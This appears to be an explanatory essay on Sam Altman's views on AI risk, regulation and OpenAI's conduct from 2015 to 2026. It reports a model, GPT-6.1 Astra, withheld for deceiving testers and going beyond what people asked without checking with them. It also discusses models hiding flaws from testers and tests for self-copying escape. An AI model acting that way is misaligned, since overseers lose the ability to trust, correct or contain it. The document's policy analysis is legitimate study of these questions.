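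Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares later published his comments, adding blunter versions because he thought he had been too polite. He wrote "hooray" in response to the sentence about existential risks, but doubted that OpenAI would live up to it, and wrote that the company seemed on track to get everyone killed. Soares thought Altman had reworded the draft to make room for other opinions without engaging with their main disagreements.

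Altman and Soares disagreed most about whether developers can learn enough about strong systems from weak ones. If a flaw appears only in a machine clever enough to hide it from its testers, testing weaker versions won't reveal it. Altman's best answer is that abilities usually arrive gradually, so some version will try to hide its flaws and do it badly. Soares expected sharper changes. The July 2026 break-ins were the kind of lesson Altman had hoped for, since they were alarming but left OpenAI able to respond. They can't settle the argument, because Soares was worried about a failure that nobody would be able to learn from.

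Altman and Soares also disagreed about pausing. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares replied that if capabilities stopped advancing immediately, researchers would still have many years of safety work to do, such as finding out what happens inside existing models. Both can be right, since a new model may be the best one to study while older ones remain poorly understood.

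Soares did not advocate public control. Altman wanted people to share the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance. Soares supported sharing the benefits, but compared giving everyone early access to "a nuclear bomb in every household", much as Scott Alexander had in 2015. He also thought committees were a bad way to avert a disaster in the short term, and he was willing for developers to work in private.

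### "My worst fears"

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, shows that the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a computer-made copy of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He later read out the opening claim of Altman's first essay, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal told Altman that he "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", called that effect his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

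The essay was about extinction, but Altman did not correct him. He answered that AI would significantly affect jobs, that nobody could predict exactly how, and that he expected future jobs to be better. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs.

Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, told the senators that he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

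So he had two invitations to repeat or withdraw his 2015 claim, and he did neither. This shows how much milder he could be in front of legislators, but it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because two weeks later he signed the public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### A licence to build

Altman was much more definite about regulation. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that part of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use AI to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman listed three:

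1. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release. One of his examples was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts would check whether a model met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

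Kennedy asked if Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme. "I love my current job," Altman replied.

Licensing is stricter than most of what Altman proposed in 2015. The agency in his second essay would have watched developers and required safeguards, whereas licensing makes a project above the threshold illegal until a regulator approves it. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without permission, and Altman agreed. The self-copying test matches Altman's worry in the first essay about programs that try to survive and reproduce.

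Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, opposed creating a new agency, partly because setting one up might delay action on present harms. She wanted Congress to rely on existing regulators and to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as elections. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same program can write a joke or a fraudulent election notice. Rules about use also do little about accidents during development, before a model has any customers.

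Hirono was also sceptical about licensing, and said she couldn't picture a scheme that covered such a vast technology. Altman answered that he wanted licensing as models approached AGI, which he said might take a long time, and not for the models of 2023. That would greatly narrow the agency's job, but it would still need a threshold based on computing power to license development as well as release.

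### "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They mentioned existential risk and made three suggestions.

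The essay proposed that the leading developers coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project for them to join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of the best systems grows each year. The essay did not suggest a specific limit or a way to measure capability. One possible measure is the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, which has lately doubled every three to four months. A limit of one doubling a year would slow progress to between a quarter and a third of that pace.

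The founders also thought there should eventually be something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer released them. The founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies could begin voluntarily, individual countries could follow with laws, and the international body would come last. Weaker systems would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say.

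Lastly, developers needed to know how to make a superintelligence safe, which the essay called an open research question. An inspector can check whether a developer has met a standard, but someone first has to know what a safe system looks like.

The proposed body would have had more power than the IAEA does. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, but the agency can't close a plant that breaks the rules, and it reports serious violations to the UN Security Council. It also doesn't inspect the nuclear weapons programmes of some countries, including the United States and China, which lead in AI. Altman had told the Senate that the plan sounded naive but had a precedent, and that the United States could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to set standards that others would have to follow.

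OpenAI's founders then explained why they were not proposing to stop the development of superintelligence. They argued that its benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, and more and more groups were trying, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

This argument is also a problem for their own plan. An authority that can find every large project to inspect it can also find those projects to stop them. Falling costs would weaken both policies, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres.

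Licensing still differs from a halt in two ways. A company allowed to continue under supervision has less reason to hide than one forced to shut down. Licensed developers would also keep improving, and might have better defences ready by the time a small group could build something dangerous. But the founders argued only against a permanent halt. Their argument hardly applies to a pause of a few years, which might require surveillance of only the largest data centres.

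### "A few thousand days"

Altman gave a clearer date in September 2024. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) quotes his blog post as saying that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Morris works out that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under 14, which gives a range from early 2030 to mid-2038. In the first essay, Altman had been unsure whether it would take ten years or a hundred. The new range is much narrower, but still loose enough to be hard to prove wrong until the late 2030s.

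The post was overwhelmingly hopeful. Altman predicted massive prosperity and eventually "the discovery of all of physics". He mentioned disruption to jobs as one of the downsides, but expected most jobs to change more slowly than people feared.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The company argued that the federal government should make such rules. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a national agency, but Congress had not created one. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

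### Against prior approval

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would harm America's chances of winning the AI race. Altman replied that it would be disastrous. He still thought some regulation was good, but had become more afraid that it would go too far.

A licence is a form of prior approval, so this is hard to reconcile with what he had told the Senate two years earlier. He may have been rejecting only a heavy-handed version. Even if he had always meant licences for later, more powerful systems, he now thought those systems were close, which by his own reasoning strengthened the case for preparing the agency. His comparison with Europe was also misleading, because the system he called disastrous was closer to his own 2023 proposal than to the EU's rules for general-purpose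 models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to notify officials and manage risks, but it does not make them wait for permission to release a model.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He reported that scientists already said AI made them two or three times as productive, and he called using AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He expected other processes to reinforce themselves too. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could run the mines, factories and trucks needed to make more robots, chips and data centres.

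Altman had presented recursive self-improvement as a reason for alarm in the first essay, but in this later piece he presented it mainly as a source of wealth. He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought that people would adapt, as they had after the industrial revolution, and that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable".

He did describe one concrete danger, that a small misalignment does a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. For example, if a chatbot with 500 million users gave dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of them, it would endanger 50,000 people. Developers can usually find and correct a fault like this because the harm is spread out and people complain, whereas the first essay was about a machine that nobody could correct.

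Under Altman's plan, developers would first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. Developers would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controlled too much of it.

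The order of the steps is sensible, and it partly answers Scott Alexander's objection to sharing AI that nobody can control. But the plan depends on companies finishing the first step before they start the second. Altman gave no test for when alignment counts as solved and proposed no regulator to decide. He said society would choose "broad bounds" on what users may do, but did not say how.

Altman had written that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and this forecast came true. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he had not expected this so soon, though.

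At other times in 2025 he sounded less calm. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that he compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project on a podcast that year. In October, he explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* why he worried more about AI changing people's opinions by accident than about a deliberate takeover. He had already told the Senate in 2023 that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest worries, though he was then thinking of elections and deliberate disinformation.

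### August 2026: too much talk of doom

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing part of its model development after finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which had just insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue.

Five days later, the podcaster David Senra released an interview in which Altman criticised how the industry talked about danger. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him complaining that many people building AI announced "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" while racing ahead so that the "bad guys" wouldn't get there first. He thought the field had "not done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says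 AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026).

The figure probably came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% the year before. That outcome is broader than destroying the world, so if Altman meant Amodei, he exaggerated the claim. Altman's complaint about racing also applies to himself. In May 2015 he emailed Musk to propose building AI, on the grounds that someone would do it anyway and it had better not be Google.

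In the interview, Altman said he worried about AI escaping human control, but also that frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave a few companies in charge. He was asking for common rules within weeks of the interview, so SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) goes too far in presenting his remarks as disagreement with Amodei's support for more government regulation.

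He also admitted that he had wrongly expected rapid disruption after GPT-4, especially among software companies. Businesses instead kept buying the same products and working in the same ways. He thought the delay would make the transition smoother. That is plausible for jobs, because a company has to reorganise before it can replace its staff. But slow adoption gives much less protection against a laboratory accident, which can happen before any customer uses the model.

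### September 2026: two dangers and a safety case

In mid-September Altman wrote on X that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. The first was losing control of AI, which he called "unacceptable", and he said that safety techniques had to stay ahead of the models' abilities (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). The second was that one person, company or country might use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. He wanted a "narrow middle path" between the two.

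The path is narrow because protecting against one danger can increase the other. If governments allow only three companies to train the most powerful systems, inspectors have fewer places to watch, but those companies gain a great deal of power. Letting anyone train such systems prevents a monopoly but creates many more chances for someone to lose control.

Selling access to everyone spreads the use of AI much more than the control of it. SiliconANGLE notes that OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, although in 2025 it released two weaker ones that people can download and modify. Altman's second danger includes companies like his own, because hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT but OpenAI alone decides how it behaves, what it costs and when to withdraw it.

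In the same week, he told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. For an AI model, the case would have to show that people could control and monitor the model and that it would act as they intended. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not go ahead merely because nobody has found a fault.

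Marcus had asked for something similar at the 2023 hearing, but he wanted outside scientists to review the case before the developer received a licence. Under the policy Altman described, OpenAI would both write the case and decide whether it was good enough, unless the common standards he wanted assigned that decision to someone else.

Altman called for the leading companies to agree on such standards for development, testing and monitoring, and to be more open about serious accidents. He wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules while competing in other ways. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also welcomed a federal safety framework. Scribner reports that he, Amodei and Musk were now calling for AI to accelerate more slowly.

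Common standards matter because a company that pauses alone falls behind. OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks that summer. A leading company can do that without falling far behind, but few would risk a six-month pause unless their rivals had to stop too.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI soon had a chance to act on Altman's words. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels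 of deception, and that it went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

Withholding the model is better evidence of Altman's willingness to slow down than any interview, because giving up a finished product costs money. It also supports his side of the argument with Soares, since the model was deceptive and its testers noticed. Soares could answer that testers know only about the deception they catch. But the decision had limits. OpenAI had already trained the model, so the safety standard stopped only its release. GPT-6 Astra, only a few weeks old, stayed on sale. The company also made the decision itself, a day before signing the voluntary White House accord.

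The following week, Altman caused a small outcry by telling Politico that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, called the message chilling, and the headline of Tangermann (2026), *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, went further than the quotation. People also accept some bad things from cars and medicines. But three weeks earlier, Altman had told Fortune that "we will not put the world in harm's way" to get the benefits. The two remarks are consistent only if he would accept only harms that the world can recover from, which is the distinction between a catastrophe and an existential risk. If a model deceives its testers, a developer may find it hard to know in advance which kind of harm it is risking.

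| | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Extinction, a risk to rank with pandemics and nuclear war | Serious safety problems, but a manageable transition | Losing control of AI, or a few people gaining too much power through it |
| Timing | Probably decades; perhaps 10 years, perhaps 100 | Better than experts in most fields, conceivably within 10 years | Takeoff has begun and superintelligence is close | Extremely capable models are here, but the economy changes slowly |
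| Regulator | A new US agency to monitor developers and require safeguards | A US licensing agency and an international inspectorate | Some rules, but no approval before release | A federal framework, common standards and cooperation with China |
| Slowing down | Slow the "bad guys" and speed up the "good guys" | Perhaps a yearly limit on growth; stopping is impractical | No proposal to slow down | Pause, or withhold a model, if there is no convincing safety case |

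## Conviction, change of mind or strategy: how the essays have been read

People disagree about what Altman believed in 2015. In February he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in May he proposed to build it. One explanation is that he acted out of conviction, because he feared the technology, thought it was coming anyway and wanted careful people to build it first. Another is that he was an ambitious investor who had wanted restraint but changed his mind and talked himself into building it. The least flattering is that he was being strategic, and echoed Elon Musk's fears to win Musk's money and the use of his name.

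Early sceptics could doubt the danger without doubting the founders' sincerity. A columnist in Fortune (2015), writing three days after OpenAI's launch, was not frightened of intelligent machines, because history suggested that people eventually harness technology. The columnist supposed that anyone who had studied computer science might be more obsessed with such machines. Doubts about Altman's honesty came later, many from people who had worked with him or given OpenAI money.

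### Building what one fears

Altman gave the conviction explanation himself in his email to Musk of 25 May 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build superhuman machine intelligence whatever Altman does.
2. What the first such machine does will matter enormously.
3. A careful developer is more likely than a careless one to make it behave well.
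4. Altman's lab would be more careful than whoever would otherwise come first.
5. Starting the lab would not make its rivals so much hastier that this advantage disappears.

On one reading, Altman was acting on the essays when he founded OpenAI, since they already contained part of the reasoning for it. In the second essay, he wrote that what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence seemed very important, and that he expected a well-funded group of very smart people to build it. He didn't say that worried people should stay out of the field.

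Altman has defended OpenAI's products in similar terms. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a profile in *The Atlantic*, reports that he had no regrets about releasing ChatGPT. He said OpenAI could have kept working in its own building for five more years, but the public could not then have prepared for the shock.

The claim that somebody will build machine intelligence anyway is easier to accept over fifty years than over five. In the same email, Altman hoped to attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. If so few people mattered in 2015, their choices could have moved the date by years, and his lab would have them working on the technology. If people who fear the technology build it because they expect others to, they also help make that expectation true.

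Trusting one's own lab to be more careful is risky for a different reason. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues described the problem in a 2016 paper and called it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that a new lab would in fact make the world slightly less safe. Ten able people each consider starting one, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. Then

chance that at least one starts a lab = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

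All ten may be sincere and fairly good judges, yet somebody will probably go ahead.

The argument has spread from lab to lab. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, Hao says that people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who expect it to bring doom both conclude that they should control it themselves. Some of these founders may be right that their lab is safer than the ones before it, but only one lab can be the safest.

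OpenAI also made its main rival hastier. Google had shown its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but not released it to the public, partly because a large company had more reputation to lose. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and by February had announced a competing product.

Altman's best reply came in his February 2023 essay on planning for AGI, where he argued that starting sooner might make progress more gradual. If people wait, chips accumulate, and whoever finds the right method can apply it on a huge scale at once. That would be a reason to develop the software quickly while hardware is scarce. But a year later, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI #16* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman wanted investors to put five to seven trillion dollars into a chip venture. Making chips plentiful would remove the scarcity his argument depends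 on.

Another reply is that only a leading lab can slow a race down, for example by keeping the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to help a careful rival that was close to success. Amodei put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands when OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment. According to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman agreed to the demand, but Amodei then found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

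Even a sincere builder could end up in that position, because a lab needs a great deal of money to stay ahead, and the people who supply it may take away the lab's freedom to stop. A worried person could honestly accept the argument for building, but it justifies a lab only while the lab is more careful than its rivals and able to act on that care. Jaan Tallinn reasoned similarly when he invested in AI companies, and he later thought the strategy had failed.

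### A change of mind that suited him

In March 2015 Altman wanted governments to act. By the end of June he was planning a lab and had suggested holding back his letter to the government until the lab was running. People who explain this as a change of mind accept that the essays were sincere, but point out how well the new conclusion suited him. He ran a firm that started companies and knew how to raise money and recruit, but he had no power to regulate.

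Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, portrays Altman as a dealmaker who loves risk and believes in technological progress almost religiously. Such a person could read Bostrom, be frightened, and still find it natural to respond by starting something.

Someone who believed the warnings and someone who merely found them useful would act the same way when safety suited their interests, so the useful evidence comes from occasions when safety required a sacrifice. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on controlling machines more intelligent than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it received 1% to 2%. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the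 worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called it "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

On the other hand, OpenAI abandoned a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's safety standard. A record like this might come from a person who takes the danger seriously but keeps finding reasons to build, or from a large company in which Altman doesn't make every decision.

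Mowshowitz thinks that Altman played up the risks when this was useful to him and plays them down now that it isn't. But he also suspects that Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for business. He qualifies this because OpenAI relied on employees who thought it an especially noble place to work, and candour may have helped to keep them. Any attempt to infer Altman's beliefs from what was convenient for him has the same problem, because almost anything he said about AI was useful to him with somebody, whether or not he believed it.

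### "An audience of one"

Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives for *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of the company. In *AI Whistleblower*, an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, she says that Altman wrote the first essay for "an audience of one", Musk, whom he was trying to persuade to co-found OpenAI. She thinks the essay mirrors Musk's language. By her account, Altman had previously talked only about engineered viruses, so he had to explain why he now considered AI a greater threat.

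In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat and that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. Altman's two essays make the same two points in the same order. But Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that August, so both men may have taken their language from that book.

A rough calculation shows how little the resemblance proves. Suppose, with invented figures, that we begin by giving strategy a 25% chance. If Altman was courting Musk, there is a 95% chance that the essays would sound like him. If Altman was an honest reader of Bostrom, there is still a 70% chance. Then

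odds of strategy = (25 ÷ 75) × (95 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.45

Odds of 0.45 are a probability of about 31%, so the resemblance raises the suspicion by only six percentage points.

Parts of the essay fit Hao's account badly. Altman told readers who were already afraid of machine intelligence that they could skip the essay, and Musk was among the people most publicly afraid of it. Altman also said he added this essay only after showing people his drafts on regulation. The comparison with viruses needs no special explanation, since anyone who calls one threat the greatest has to compare it with others.

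The dates are a bigger problem for the claim that Altman was recruiting a co-founder. There is no sign that he had a lab in mind in February, three months before he proposed one to Musk, and Musk agreed to commit money only in November. Hao may be right that Altman wanted Musk's attention, but that is a much smaller claim. Still, the dates don't rule out that Musk influenced Altman's fears. Altman wrote in 2019 that Musk had taken him round the SpaceX factory "many years ago", so the two may have talked about AI before the essays.

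Hao's broader point, that Altman suits his words to his listeners, has better support. She notes that he has described AGI to Congress as something that will cure cancer and to customers as an amazing digital assistant, while OpenAI's deal with Microsoft defined it in terms of $100 billion in earnings. Farrow and Marantz report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. When they pressed him for evidence, he said he had "heard things", and he never supplied any. Altman doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. The claim is striking because he had proposed his own Manhattan Project to Musk two years earlier. But people also suit their words to their listeners when they are saying what they believe.

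Hao told Big Think that Musk and Altman both "already had an egotistical motive" when they founded OpenAI. On Democracy Now! she argued that Altman made the lab a non-profit because he was late to the field and couldn't match Google's money, so he needed a mission to attract researchers and goodwill. She also recalled a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company. The post suggests that he understood the commercial value of a mission well before OpenAI, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved the one he chose.

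### Musk's two versions

Musk has accused Altman of deceiving him, but his first lawsuit did not claim fraud, and his lawyers described events differently in the second. He withdrew the first suit in June 2024 and filed the second two months later, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

| | First complaint, February 2024 | Second complaint, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | California state court | Federal court |
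| Leading claim | Breach of contract | Fraud |
| Altman's concern about AI in 2015 | He "purported to share" Musk's | He "feigned altruism" |
| When he betrayed Musk | In 2023, with the secrecy around GPT-4 and the ties to Microsoft | From the beginning |
| When he proposed the regulation letter | Later in March, after the second essay | Early March |

The legal claims explain much of the difference. To prove a breach of contract, Musk had to show what Altman had promised and that he broke the promise, but to prove promissory fraud, he had to show that Altman did not intend to keep the promise when he made it. The harsher account of Altman's intentions therefore appeared alongside a legal claim that required it. That account could still be true, but Fortune (2024) judged that a plan to defraud Musk at the founding would be hard to demonstrate without clear evidence.

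The second complaint also supports the strategy explanation less than its language suggests. Musk's lawyers called the non-profit "the hook for Altman's long con". But their account of how Altman won Musk over began with the regulation letter and left out the essays, which Musk's lawyers had quoted five months earlier. They wrote that Altman proposed the lab in May after "sensing opportunity", which fits an opportunist better than someone carrying out a plan he had made by February.

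### The people who read the drafts

The seven people Altman thanked for reading drafts included Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, but not Musk. That is an odd choice of readers if he was writing for Musk alone. A newcomer who wanted to get the subject right would consult people like these three.

Commenters on online forums have suggested that Altman was trying to win over people who worried about AI safety. Some of them did later help OpenAI. Amodei joined it, and Karnofsky's organisation helped to fund it. But Altman would have needed unusual foresight to flatter them early in 2015 for the sake of a lab he had not yet proposed.

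Karnofsky and Amodei both later clashed with Altman over OpenAI. Karnofsky, by then on its board, objected to the new for-profit company because he thought the plan severely undervalued the non-profit. According to notes from the time that Farrow and Marantz cite, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Amodei wrote in his own notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". In The Diary Of A CEO, Hao says Amodei had thought Altman agreed with him, but came to feel that Altman had used Amodei's skills for a vision Amodei fundamentally opposed.

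Hao found opinion of Altman more polarised than that of any other technology executive she had covered. People who shared his vision thought him a great asset, while those who didn't felt manipulated. Amodei and Karnofsky's later objections deserve some weight because both had seen the essays in draft, but they objected to how Altman ran OpenAI, which is poor evidence of what he believed when he asked for their comments.

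### The promise to support regulation

In the email of 25 May, Altman promised that the lab would "aggressively support" all regulation. He did ask the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI has acted differently towards actual bills. Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compares this conduct with the first essay. The company lobbied against California's SB 1047 and lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act. It also sent a sheriff with a subpoena to the home of a campaigner for SB 53, California's transparency law, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing non-profit groups.

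OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because such rules should be federal. That reason doesn't fit its support for a state bill in Illinois. The bill would protect the company from liability for serious harm caused by its models if it had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally. Farrow and Marantz charge more generally that OpenAI quietly lobbied against bills whose provisions largely matched what Altman had requested in public.

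OpenAI has not come close to keeping Altman's promise, although he made it casually in a private email and no company would support every regulation. This counts against the idea that the company put the essays into practice, because a careful developer that fears a race should want rules that also bind its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about what Altman believed in 2015, since by the time of these bills he ran one of the companies they would restrain. Platformer itself accepts that he and other chief executives were honest when they warned of new risks.

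A change of mind explains this record best. Altman published his fears before he is known to have had a lab to promote, and his company's support for rules weakened once the rules began to apply to it. The strategic reading needs evidence from early 2015 that he did not mean what he wrote, but Musk's complaints and Hao's interviews provide only resemblances and later conduct.

### What Altman said under oath, and what the jury decided

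At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Altman neither repeated nor withdrew the first essay's opening claim. He told Senator John Kennedy under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he later acknowledged a small indirect stake through an old Y Combinator fund. Holding so little equity makes simple greed an unlikely motive for founding the lab, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Most of the people Farrow and Marantz interviewed thought Altman had an exceptional will to power, and he didn't need shares to run the company.

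Musk's second lawsuit, in which he sought $150 billion, went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and the exhibits included Altman's June 2015 plan for the lab. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued Musk had himself supported ideas for a commercial structure. In May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case.

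A time limit of this kind usually starts to run when the person suing knew, or should have known, of the wrong. The first complaint gives some idea of how early Musk had grounds for suspicion. In 2017, when his co-founders were considering a for-profit company, Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who gave a start-up free funding. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, more than five years before he filed the second suit, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

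The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had deceived anyone, and any appeal would also have to begin with whether Musk sued in time. Time limits apply to true accusations too, so Musk could have lost on this ground even if Altman had believed nothing he wrote in the essays.
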